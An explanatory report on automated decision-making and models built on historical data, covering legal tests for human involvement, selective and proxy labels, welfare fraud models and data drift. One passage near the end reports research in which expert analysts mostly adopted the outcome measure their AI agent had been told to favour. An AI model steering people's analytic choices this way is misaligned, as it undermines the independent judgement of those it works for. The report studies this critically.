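# Automated decisions without human judgement, and the limits of models built on historical data

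## What an automated decision is and how a prediction becomes one

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that an official, a loan officer or a recruiter would otherwise make, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, offer an interview, or release a defendant before trial. It is older than artificial intelligence. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a committee inquiry, describes a program that calculates a payment from a formula in a statute as an example at the simple end. Systems at the complex end use machine learning, meaning software that derives its own rules from examples. These examples are historical data, or records of past cases and their outcomes, and many of the possible problems start with those records.

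An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone confirms without examining the case. Decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to someone who examines the case and then decides. If nobody examines the case, the decision is automated even if the organisation calls its system decision support.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reached a related view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and sends the score to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice did not accept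 that only the clients made decisions. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score already counts as a decision. Its reasoning was partly practical. If only the lender decided, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it generally does not know how the score is calculated.

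In Britain, the legal test for whether a decision is automated is whether it had "meaningful human involvement". Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, a reviewer should look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits, weigh the relevant data and have the authority to change the result (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). This applies to each person's case, so if an organisation only makes spot checks, the unchecked decisions are still automated. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late. If the HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the manager has made the decision.

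A right to complain after a decision does not have the same effect as human involvement during it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes such involvement from human intervention, a review that people can request once software has decided.

The ICO's draft also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule set by a person, such as a payment page that rejects cards the business does not take. Relying on that exclusion when judging a system is risky, because a simple rule can do a great deal of damage when it is applied to a bad database.

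### Three kinds of system

Automated decisions raise different problems depending on where the software's rule came from. This report groups rules by origin, following the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*

In a rule-based system, people write fixed rules and programmers turn them into code. This includes data matching, where software compares two databases and flags people whose records disagree. No model learns from past cases, so gaps and prejudices in old case files cannot enter through training. But programmers can make mistakes or decide for themselves what a vague policy means, and the data may be wrong or out of date. A form also has no place for a fact that nobody foresaw. In one assessment for state-funded home care, the form had a field for foot problems, and the assessor entered "none" because the claimant was an amputee.

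Other systems are trained to reproduce past human decisions. For example, a program can learn to mark essays from the marks that teachers gave. Its accuracy is then measured by how closely it matches the teachers, so repeating their errors counts as accurate. The program can also match their marks quite well by giving higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary, since good writers tend to have large vocabularies, even if it never tests whether an essay makes sense.

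Predictive models learn which characteristics went together with some outcome, such as repayment of a loan. SCHUFA's scoring rests on this idea: it places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and expects similar behaviour. The outcome has to be something that the records contain, and often that is only a proxy label, a recorded outcome standing in for the thing one wants to know. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list several. COMPAS, a tool for American bail decisions, uses re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court as its measure of pretrial risk. ImpactPro, which helps to choose patients for a programme of extra care, uses healthcare costs as its measure of medical need. (Wang and colleagues regard systems of this kind as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.)

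Proxy labels and selective labels are mainly problems for predictive models. Labels are selective when outcomes exist only for people who received a certain treatment. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Models that imitate staff can also suffer from selective labels if the files cover only the cases that staff chose to open. Both kinds of learned model are subject to drift, a change in the population or in how characteristics relate to outcomes after the data were collected. They are also subject to predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Poor human review and careless expansion can undermine any system, including a simple rule.

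### One welfare application, from record to action

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows the whole path from prediction to decision. The city built this model to select welfare applications for closer review, and piloted it in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documentation and had the city run tests on the real data. It describes this work in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

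The model was trained on past investigations. Each case had a label, the recorded result that a model learns to predict, which here was whether the application was "investigation worthy". The city described each applicant by 15 features, variables about the person's behaviour and characteristics. None referred explicitly to gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some might correlate with them. Training meant finding how the features related to the label. The software could then turn the features of a new application into a risk score.

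A prediction becomes a decision when it triggers an action. The city set a threshold of 0.56 and sent applications that scored above it to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. People chose both the threshold and what followed from it, which could have been a phone call instead.

Smart Check is much closer to an imitation of past caseworkers than to a model that predicts wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports describe it as designed to replicate the first screening by staff, and the city admitted that the model's labelling was open to subjective interpretation. According to the textbook chapter, such imitation is common: where no objective record of the outcome exists, a model that seems to predict a fact reproduces somebody's judgement. A buyer can find out whether a model does this by asking who produced the labels.

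Whether Smart Check automated a decision or supported one seems to depend on which decision one means. The City of Amsterdam described it in the Dutch register of government algorithms as supporting the caseworker. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. A person still decided whether to refuse the benefit, so the model supported that decision. But if the score alone sent an application to an investigator, the decision to investigate was automated, and an investigation is a serious thing to undergo.

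### Four results, and who pays for them

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the city's first model. For every 100 applicants with Dutch nationality, they work out roughly as follows.

| | Application deserved investigation | Application did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 21 right flags | 14 wrong flags (false positives) |
| Model passed it | 26 wrong passes (false negatives) | 39 right passes |

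Of the 35 applicants flagged, 21 deserved investigation, a hit rate of 60%. These proportions are unlikely to hold in daily use, because the hit rate depends heavily on the base rate (how common people who deserve investigation are). Nearly half of the people in this table deserved investigation, whereas the city's staff had ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

The two errors affect different people. An applicant whom the model wrongly flags has to let an investigator look into her bank account or come into her home, which Lighthouse Reports describe as stressful and at times traumatic. A wrong pass costs public money, at least at first. It can also affect the claimant later, because an office that discovers an overpayment will want the money back. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of a fraud model, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lists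 avoiding such debts among the benefits of checking before payment.

Raising the threshold above 0.56 would turn some of the 14 wrong flags into right passes, but probably also some of the 21 right flags into wrong passes. The choice of threshold depends on how many needless home visits one would accept to prevent one overpayment, a number one cannot get from statistics.

Missing a case can also do more harm than flagging one wrongly. Claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, send the DWP about two million messages a month through their online accounts. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a tool that searches these messages for words and phrases that may signal a risk of harm, gives each a weight, and marks the message urgent if the result passes a threshold. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a staff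 member's time, but a missed warning may leave a message from someone in danger waiting in the queue. The sensible threshold is therefore low, rather than high as it would be for a tool that stops payments.

### Why organisations take the person out

Volume is the most obvious reason to automate decisions, and a fair one. The DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance, which is money to live on until the first regular payment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. It now uses a model to score the requests, and sends those with a high score, plus a random control group, to a member of staff. The DWP reports that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection, and that honest claimants whom it flags wait a median of one day longer. This does not show that the model does better than an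 experienced official choosing which files to open. Even so, sparing most honest claimants an appointment is a real benefit, because attending one is a burden for someone with no money.

The DWP also maintains that a person makes all payment decisions. But it measures delay by comparing flagged requests with requests "approved automatically". So the human step covers refusals, while at least some approvals are automated decisions. Few claimants would complain about an automatic approval, but a wrong one goes unnoticed unless the control group or some other check catches it.

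Private firms are often more open about cost. Wang and colleagues quote a claim by the makers of Velogica, a life insurance tool, that people underwrite fewer than 5% of applications, while the lending firm Upstart claims it fully automates about three-quarters of its loans. These are sales claims, but they show what the sellers think buyers want.

Consistency is a good argument for automating decisions. Two people with the same facts can receive different answers because they met different officials, or the same official on a different day, and software removes that kind of luck. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that an organisation can audit and improve fixed criteria, which is harder to do with the habits of individual caseworkers. But a rule can be applied consistently and still be irrelevant to the decision, as in the textbook chapter's example of a coach who always picks the track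 team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

The last attraction is that software looks neutral. Anton van den Hengel, a professor who gave evidence to the Australian inquiry, defended a version of this view, arguing that people are biased too and that "you can ask a machine how biased it is" and get a true answer. He has a point, since one can run a model on thousands of cases and count its errors for each group, but someone has to run that test. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

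### Nobody looks, or somebody looks without checking

Over-reliance on software takes two forms, and they call for different remedies.

In an automated decision, no person examines the case before the software's output takes effect. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it matched claimants against Home Office travel data to find people who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants. HMRC then expanded the scheme and, as the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee records, removed the employment checks. According to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact*, a newspaper account of the auditors' findings, this happened because HMRC was short of experienced staff.

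The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and that the share that proved ineligible fell to 38%. The missing check may not be the only cause of the fall. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, also from the National Audit Office, reports savings of £60 million, but also that HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. HMRC used a data match, not a learned model, and stopped payments before anyone had looked for evidence that the claimants were still in the country.

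In the other form, a person looks at the case but does not check it. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but in practice frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, uses this case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to illustrate what some researchers call "quasi-automation". Frequent agreement alone cannot show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, because officers who examined every file carefully would also often agree with a good tool. The EDPS proposes presuming automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations, and building in effective oversight accordingly.

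The same problem seems to occur in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often rely on automated tools without effective human oversight.

HMRC could have restored human review, or at least the employment check, before the suspension. Durham already had a person at that stage, and a second reviewer would have added little. The DWP tries to prevent officials from deferring to its fraud model's score. The official who receives a flagged request does not see the score or learn that the model sent it, and random control cases arrive in the same queue. The official may still find a file a little suspicious simply because it arrived.

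## Finding what past records leave out

A model built on historical data can use only what people recorded, and past decisions determined much of what they could record. A lender has no repayment record for applicants it refused, and a hospital usually keeps better records of what it spent on a patient than of how ill the patient was. These gaps are hard to spot in the dataset because every row may look complete, and an accuracy test on the same rows usually won't reveal them. Anyone judging a system should therefore examine the records it was built on before looking at its accuracy figures.

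### Outcomes that past decisions hid

The problem of selective labels arises, for example, when a developer wants a model that predicts which defendants would reoffend if a judge released them before trial. The records show this only for the defendants who were released, because the judge kept the others in jail.

Let X be everything the record contains about a defendant, D the judge's decision (1 for release, 0 for detention) and Y the outcome (1 for a new offence, 0 for none). The developer wants P(Y=1 | X), the probability that a defendant with record X would reoffend if released. But Y exists only where D = 1, so training yields P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability among defendants whom the judge considered safe enough to release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these are different quantities.

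Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases 600 of them.

| | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Rate | Outcome in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 60 | 10% | Yes |
| Detained | 400 | 160 | 40% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | Only in part |

The true rate is the weighted average 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. The model learns a rate of 10% because its training data includes outcomes only for the top row. A court that relied on the model and released all 1,000 would expect 100 new offences but see 220.

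The judge could tell these defendants apart by using something outside their identical records. Perhaps one man threatened a witness in the courtroom, and another had a sister who offered him a room. If the judge had picked the 600 by lot, the released and the detained would have reoffended at the same rate, and the model would have been right. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when, among people with the same record, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. A skilled judge's choices violate this condition, so records of better decisions can be more misleading.

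An ordinary test will not catch the error. Developers usually hold back some of the records, run the model on them and compare its predictions with what happened. But the held-back records also come from released defendants, so when the model predicts that 10% will reoffend, about 10% do, and the model looks well calibrated. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on research into this problem, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system one hopes to improve.

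A model trained on past decisions can reverse the old decider's prejudices as well as copy them. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) considers police searches, where the data record whether a pedestrian carried contraband only if an officer chose to search. Suppose officers search 1,000 people from one group on very slight suspicion and find something on 50 of them, or 5%. They search 200 people from another group, only on strong suspicion, and find something on 40, or 20%. A model trained on these searches will rate the second group as riskier, even though the officers were harsher to the first. Knowing whom the old system treated badly is therefore not enough to predict which way the new one will err.

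### Repairing the gap, and what each repair assumes

Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the kinds of people whose outcomes are rarely recorded. If an official released only one in ten people with a certain record, each person released counts ten times. This works when the record contains the official's reasons, but it doesn't help with the 1,000 defendants above because, as far as the record shows, they all had the same 60% chance of release. The 600 who were released all get the same weight, so the average stays at 10%. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that such weighting generally fails when officials acted on predictive information that is missing from the data.

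**Comparing lenient and strict deciders.** Contraction, a method from 2017, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge's group of 1,000 defendants is similar overall, though records vary within each group. A strict judge releases 600 and a lenient one 900. The analyst sorts the lenient judge's 900 by the model's risk score and removes the 300 with the highest scores. The outcomes of the remaining 600 are known because the lenient judge released them all. The analyst can then compare their offences with those of the strict judge's 600 and see whether the model would have chosen better at the same release rate.

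The comparison is worthless if the two caseloads differ, for example because the lenient judge sits in a court that handles minor offences. It also can't show what would happen if a model released more people than the most lenient judge did, and it becomes unreliable if that judge heard few cases or detained many people whom the model would have released. The comparison can only test a model, so a developer who finds that the model does badly still has no outcomes from which to train a better one.

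**Setting bounds on the missing outcomes.** An analyst can also calculate a range for the reoffending rate without guessing the missing outcomes. Between none and all of the 400 detained defendants would have reoffended, so the true rate for the whole 1,000 is between 6% (60 people) and 46% (460 people). That range needs no assumption about how the judge decided, but it is too wide to be of much use by itself. Modest assumptions narrow it. If the people the judge detained were at least as risky as the people released, the lower end rises to 10%. Data from a more lenient judge also narrow the range. If she released 900 of 1,000 comparable defendants and 160 reoffended, only 100 outcomes are missing and the range is 16% to 26%.

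Bounds can sometimes settle a comparison even when they leave the rates uncertain. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another rule would be more accurate than the existing one for both of two groups, without widening the gap in how often it selects them. A similar question arises in American employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Liu, Molinari and Velez fill in every missing outcome with whatever the existing rule predicted, which makes that rule look as accurate as possible on those cases. If an alternative still does better, the result holds whatever the missing outcomes were.

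This idea seems very useful to a regulator, because the operator cannot argue that the missing cases would have vindicated its system. However, the result covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one measure each of accuracy and fairness. It also excludes kinds of people for whom the data contain no outcomes, or only one sort of outcome. The paper is a preliminary version, and its applications to real data are still in preparation.

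**Using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes.** When every official makes the same decision, there is no lenient official to compare with. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating this agreement as expert knowledge. They build a model that predicts the officials' decisions. If it gives a person less than a 5% chance of receiving the treatment that would reveal the outcome, they fill in the outcome that the officials evidently expected.

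The researchers tried this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which takes over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only the investigated reports have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. The dataset had 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children. The repair changed little on the real data, probably because workers were rarely confident enough that a call needed no investigation. It made a large difference on partly simulated data, where workers confidently and correctly screened out many calls. The model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that were not investigated, and the problem did not show up when the model was tested only on investigated calls.

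The repair depends on officials being right when they agree. They may agree because they share a prejudice, in which case the repair adds that prejudice to the data as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues left that case to later work.

The problem is harder in medicine. After a cardiac arrest, many patients lie in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether he would have woken. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, more than half, it was impossible to know whether they would have recovered, because of a decision to limit treatment or another event, such as organ failure. A model trained to count all these deaths as failures to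 recover largely learns when doctors limited treatment in the past.

Three to five clinical experts had reviewed each case with an unknowable outcome and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared models that used these estimates with models that ignored them. They judged the models' predictions against actual outcomes where these were known, and separately against the experts' estimates for the other patients.

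| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random one who did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The three models have practically the same AUC. But for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the model trained on known outcomes differs from the experts by 41 points on average, mostly by predicting a higher chance of recovery. A hospital that chose among the models by AUC would miss this difference, even though a predicted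 chance near 1% can affect whether treatment continues.

The last column does not measure accuracy, because the experts may share the pessimism that led colleagues to withdraw treatment, and no later observation can correct them. The model that agreed with them most also got the probabilities badly wrong for patients whose outcomes were known, partly because it lowered nearly everyone's estimated chances. I think the estimates are still useful, mainly because they show how much the choice of model matters for these patients.

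**Approving some cases at random.** The remaining remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. Suppose the court releases 40 of the 400 detained defendants at random, and 16 reoffend. That suggests a rate of 40% among the detained, with a margin of error from about 25% to 55%. The rate for all 1,000 defendants would then be between 16% and 28%. The method assumes only that the selection was random and that someone recorded the outcomes, so it doesn't require guessing how the judge made decisions.

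A court is unlikely to agree to this because it would mean 16 new offences, each with its own victims. A lender can more easily approve a small random share of the applicants it would have refused and treat the losses as the cost of information. Fraud checks are easier still, because the hidden outcomes belong to people whom nobody investigated, and a few extra checks would reveal them. The DWP does this with a random control group for Universal Credit advances. Randomly assigning life support would be monstrous. The most trustworthy remedy is therefore available mainly where mistakes do little harm. Elsewhere, the organisation has to rely on an assumption, which it should at least write down.

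### A recorded outcome that stands in for another

Sometimes nearly everyone has a recorded outcome, but it is only a proxy label. Besides re-arrest and the cost of care, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of supervisors' reviews, which stand in for job performance.

A proxy label, such as re-arrest used in place of reoffending, does harm when its link to the real outcome differs between groups. Suppose 20% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police patrol one heavily and catch half of those who reoffend, but catch only a quarter in the other. Re-arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and testing it against re-arrest records won't reveal the error.

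More data can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes developers' frequent assumption that an extra feature either improves a prediction or does no harm. In the example above, a model without the defendant's address could not have told the neighbourhoods apart. Adding the address improves its prediction of re-arrest because the model can then learn where the police patrol.

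A well-known case of a bad proxy comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool that picked out patients with complex health needs for extra help. The tool used a patient's predicted cost as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

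The tool's scores were well calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients. But because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

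That calculation measures the size of the problem, not the effect of a new label, which the researchers tested separately. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained their own model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the tool repeated the analysis on its own national data and also found the disparity. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

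A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. The researchers found the fault by taking patients with the same score and comparing them on a second measure of what the tool was supposed to find. An organisation can run the same check before buying a tool if it has such a measure, even for only a sample of people.

### Labels that are old human decisions

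In some datasets the label is just an official's past decision. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the classic example. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

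The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the Commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

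The program was a success by the standard Franglen had set. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and only reflected what the selectors already did. That is fair but incomplete, because the program applied the panel's average prejudice to every applicant, whereas individual selectors may have varied. Automation also gave staff a reason not to check for bias. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report it.

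About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, a higher share than at most London medical schools and well above the 5% at Westminster. A reviewer who looked only at admitted students would have thought well of the school. Checking for discrimination required the share among applicants, which nobody had because the application form did not ask about racial origin. Leaving that question out had not prevented discrimination, and had made it harder to detect. The commission recommended adding it.

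Such labels remain human judgements even after they are cleaned. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* criticises a model trained on 2,094 polygraph recordings, each labelled with a human examiner's conclusion. The developers found 30 problematic conclusions and had reviewers change them. The paper objects that the labels are still opinions, and that nobody knows which of the people examined were lying. An error rate calculated from such labels measures disagreement with examiners. Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label has the same weakness, which a city can at least disclose when it reports the model's accuracy.

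### Groups with few records

A dataset can have accurate labels and still contain too few people from some groups. Suppose it holds 5,000 people from a large group and 50 from a small one, and 10% of each have the outcome being predicted. The large group then has 500 examples of the outcome and the small group has five. These records place the true rate between about 9% and 11% for the large group, but only between about 4% and 21% for the small one. Five examples are also far too few to show which features go with the outcome.

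When a model has few records of a small group, it applies what it learned from the large one. This sometimes works. When it fails, the overall error rate barely changes. For example, if the small group makes up 1% of cases, and the model is wrong about 40% of that group and 10% of the large one, its total error rate is 10.3%.

Past decisions often cause the shortage. A bank that turned away most recent immigrants has few repayment records from them, and if a model trained on those records also turns them away, the next dataset will have the same gap. In the extreme case, a group has no recorded outcomes at all. Judges in New Hampshire, for instance, may be unable to release defendants arrested for murder, so there would be no records of how those defendants behave after release. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a model can then learn about the group only by extrapolating from people unlike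 them, or from assumptions that somebody adds. Collecting more data in the same way will not help, so the organisation has to seek out records from the missing group or not use the system for those cases.

### Whether more capable AI helps

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that their warnings about automated decision systems apply to both classical models and generative AI. But language models can read case notes, which older models didn't use. If the judge wrote down why he detained someone, that reason can now be included in the inputs X, which makes the assumption that outcomes are missing at random more believable.

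Even when notes distinguish two kinds of defendant, they may not show how risky each kind is. Suppose that the notes on the 400 detained defendants all mention a threat to a witness, and that the judge released nobody who had made one. A language model can now tell the two kinds of defendant apart, but it can't learn from outcomes how risky the detained ones are, because no released defendant has such a note. The notes show that the 10% figure does not apply to them, but not that the correct figure is 40%. A language model might offer a plausible guess from its general knowledge, much as the cardiac experts did, and the guess would need the same caution.

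Analysts also use language models to write the code that builds a predictive model, and often let them choose what it should predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested how well language models make that choice. The problem they studied is related to selective labels, but here everyone has a recorded outcome, and the past decision altered it. For example, a worker at a child-welfare hotline needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates, but the records include many children whom social workers investigated and helped. A model trained on all the records will learn that children who respond well to help are at low risk, so it may advise the hotline to turn away children for whom help works.

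Zhang and Coston gave the task to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the settings of child welfare, a healthcare programme and job training. They varied how much guidance the request gave and collected 9,240 responses. They accepted code that trained only on people who did not receive the intervention, or that used one of two equivalent adjustments. The table shows the share of responses whose code had the right prediction target, for six models tested in August 2026 and five newer ones tested in September.

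| Setting | No guidance, August models | No guidance, newer models | Plain description of the setting, August models | Plain description of the setting, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models clearly could solve the problem, since they nearly always did when given a few ordinary sentences on how the intervention affects people and when staff would use the predictions. Without those sentences, they mostly built the wrong thing. The high score for job training may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset, which researchers have used for decades to study this problem.

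Often the explanation mentioned the difficulty but the code did not account for it. With no guidance, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses. Most of those responses warned that the code predicted risk under past practice, which helps an analyst who reads the explanation and knows why the warning matters. Some analysts may not act on it, however. Zhang and Coston cite research by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

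Even the accepted answer, training only on children whom nobody investigated, assumes that the record contains the call workers' reasons. If it does not, the estimate will be wrong in the same way as in the bail example, where training on the released defendants gave 10% instead of 22%. Zhang and Coston state that their procedures need this assumption. When the language models were told to train only on people without the intervention, nearly all of them complied, but only 2.4% of the August models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' correct responses included any assumption that would make this valid.

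The study has several limits. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and nobody ran the code. Another language model did most of the scoring, though it agreed closely with a human on the main measure. The study also did not address proxy labels. The healthcare task used cost as its outcome, so a response could score full marks and still reproduce the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

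### Questions to put to a dataset

The order matters, because a bad answer early on can make the later questions pointless.

1. What does the organisation need to know about a person, and under which decision? "Risk" is too vague. "The chance that this child comes to harm if we do not investigate" is an answer that one can check against the data.

2. What does the label record, and who recorded it? It may be an event, a proxy or an official's opinion. If it is an opinion, the seller should claim only that the model imitates officials, and the buyer should ask whether those officials deserve imitation.

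3. If the label is a proxy, does it mean the same thing for every group? Take people with equal scores and compare them on some other measure of the real outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Where no such measure exists, collect one for a sample before going further.

4. Whose outcomes are missing, and which past decision hid them? Ask for the number of people refused, detained or never investigated, as well as the number in the training data. Many developers will have to go back to the original files for this.

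5. Did the past decision change the outcomes that are present? If people received help, treatment or supervision, their results do not show what would have happened without it.

6. What did the old deciders know that the record lacks? Ask some of them. If they relied on interviews, phone calls or behaviour in a courtroom, weighting the data will not repair the gap.

7. How many recorded outcomes of each kind are there for each group on which the organisation will use the system? A total for the whole dataset is no substitute. If a group has only a handful, leave its cases to a person until better data exist.

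8. Would the decision to use the system survive the worst plausible values for the missing outcomes? If it would, the gap may be tolerable. If not, the organisation needs random approvals, a comparison between deciders or expert estimates, and somebody should sign for the assumption that comes with the choice.

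## Checking whether the past still resembles the present

A dataset can have complete records and sound labels and still be out of date. Anyone approving a model therefore has to check whether the cases it will be used on resemble those it was trained on. This check has to continue after launch, because the world changes and because using a model can change the people and outcomes it predicts.

### Different applicants, or different outcomes

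Drift covers two changes that need different checks. One is a change in P(X), the mix of recorded features X among the people who arrive. The other is a change in P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome Y for people with given features.

Suppose a lender's model predicts default only from whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed. It has learned default rates of 5% for salaried borrowers and 15% for self-employed ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the lender approves all 1,000 applicants each year.

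| | Salaried | Self-employed | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 800 | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| P(X) changes: more self-employed applicants | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| P(Y\|X) changes: salaried default rate rises to 10% | 800 | 200 | 70 | 110 |

When more self-employed people apply, the model stays accurate because each group behaves as it did before, and the lender can see the change at once by comparing new application forms with old ones. When salaried borrowers start to default more often, the forms look the same as they did in the training year, so no analysis of them can reveal the problem, and the lender finds out when people stop paying. News that a large local employer has closed would be a useful warning. So would a run of missed first payments, although these are already an early outcome.

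A change in P(X) can still do harm. If the lender refused everyone with a predicted default rate above 12%, it would turn away 500 people instead of 200. New applicants may also come from groups with few records in the model's training data.

The two changes are harder to separate in practice because forms omit information about applicants. If last year's self-employed applicants were mostly dentists and this year's are mostly delivery drivers, a form that records only "self-employed" shows no difference between them, but the default rate for that category changes. A change in an unrecorded feature of the applicants therefore looks like a change in P(Y|X).

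Using a model in a new place raises the same problem as using it in a later year. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because developers usually build these models for a different population, task or setting.

### Zillow Offers: a forecast that stopped working

In 2018, the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, repaired and resold homes. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) explained that the business had depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested the idea on historical data. It aimed to keep its average result per home within 2% of breaking even. Instead, it made an average profit of 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

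The main change was in P(Y|X), so a house with the same rooms in the same street sold for a different price than the forecast implied. Rich Barton, the chief executive, listed a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. He acknowledged that the forecasts had been too high at times and too low at others, by more than the company had thought possible.

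Accurate estimates of current prices did little to protect Zillow. In its annual report for 2021, the company put the median error of the Zestimate, its public valuation tool, at 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Errors on individual houses tend to cancel out over thousands of purchases, but when a whole market departs from the forecast, most of the errors are in the same direction. Owners could also decline an offer, and only about a tenth of the serious sellers who asked for one sold to Zillow. Owners were probably more likely to accept when Zillow had overvalued their homes, so the errors would not have cancelled out completely even in a calm market.

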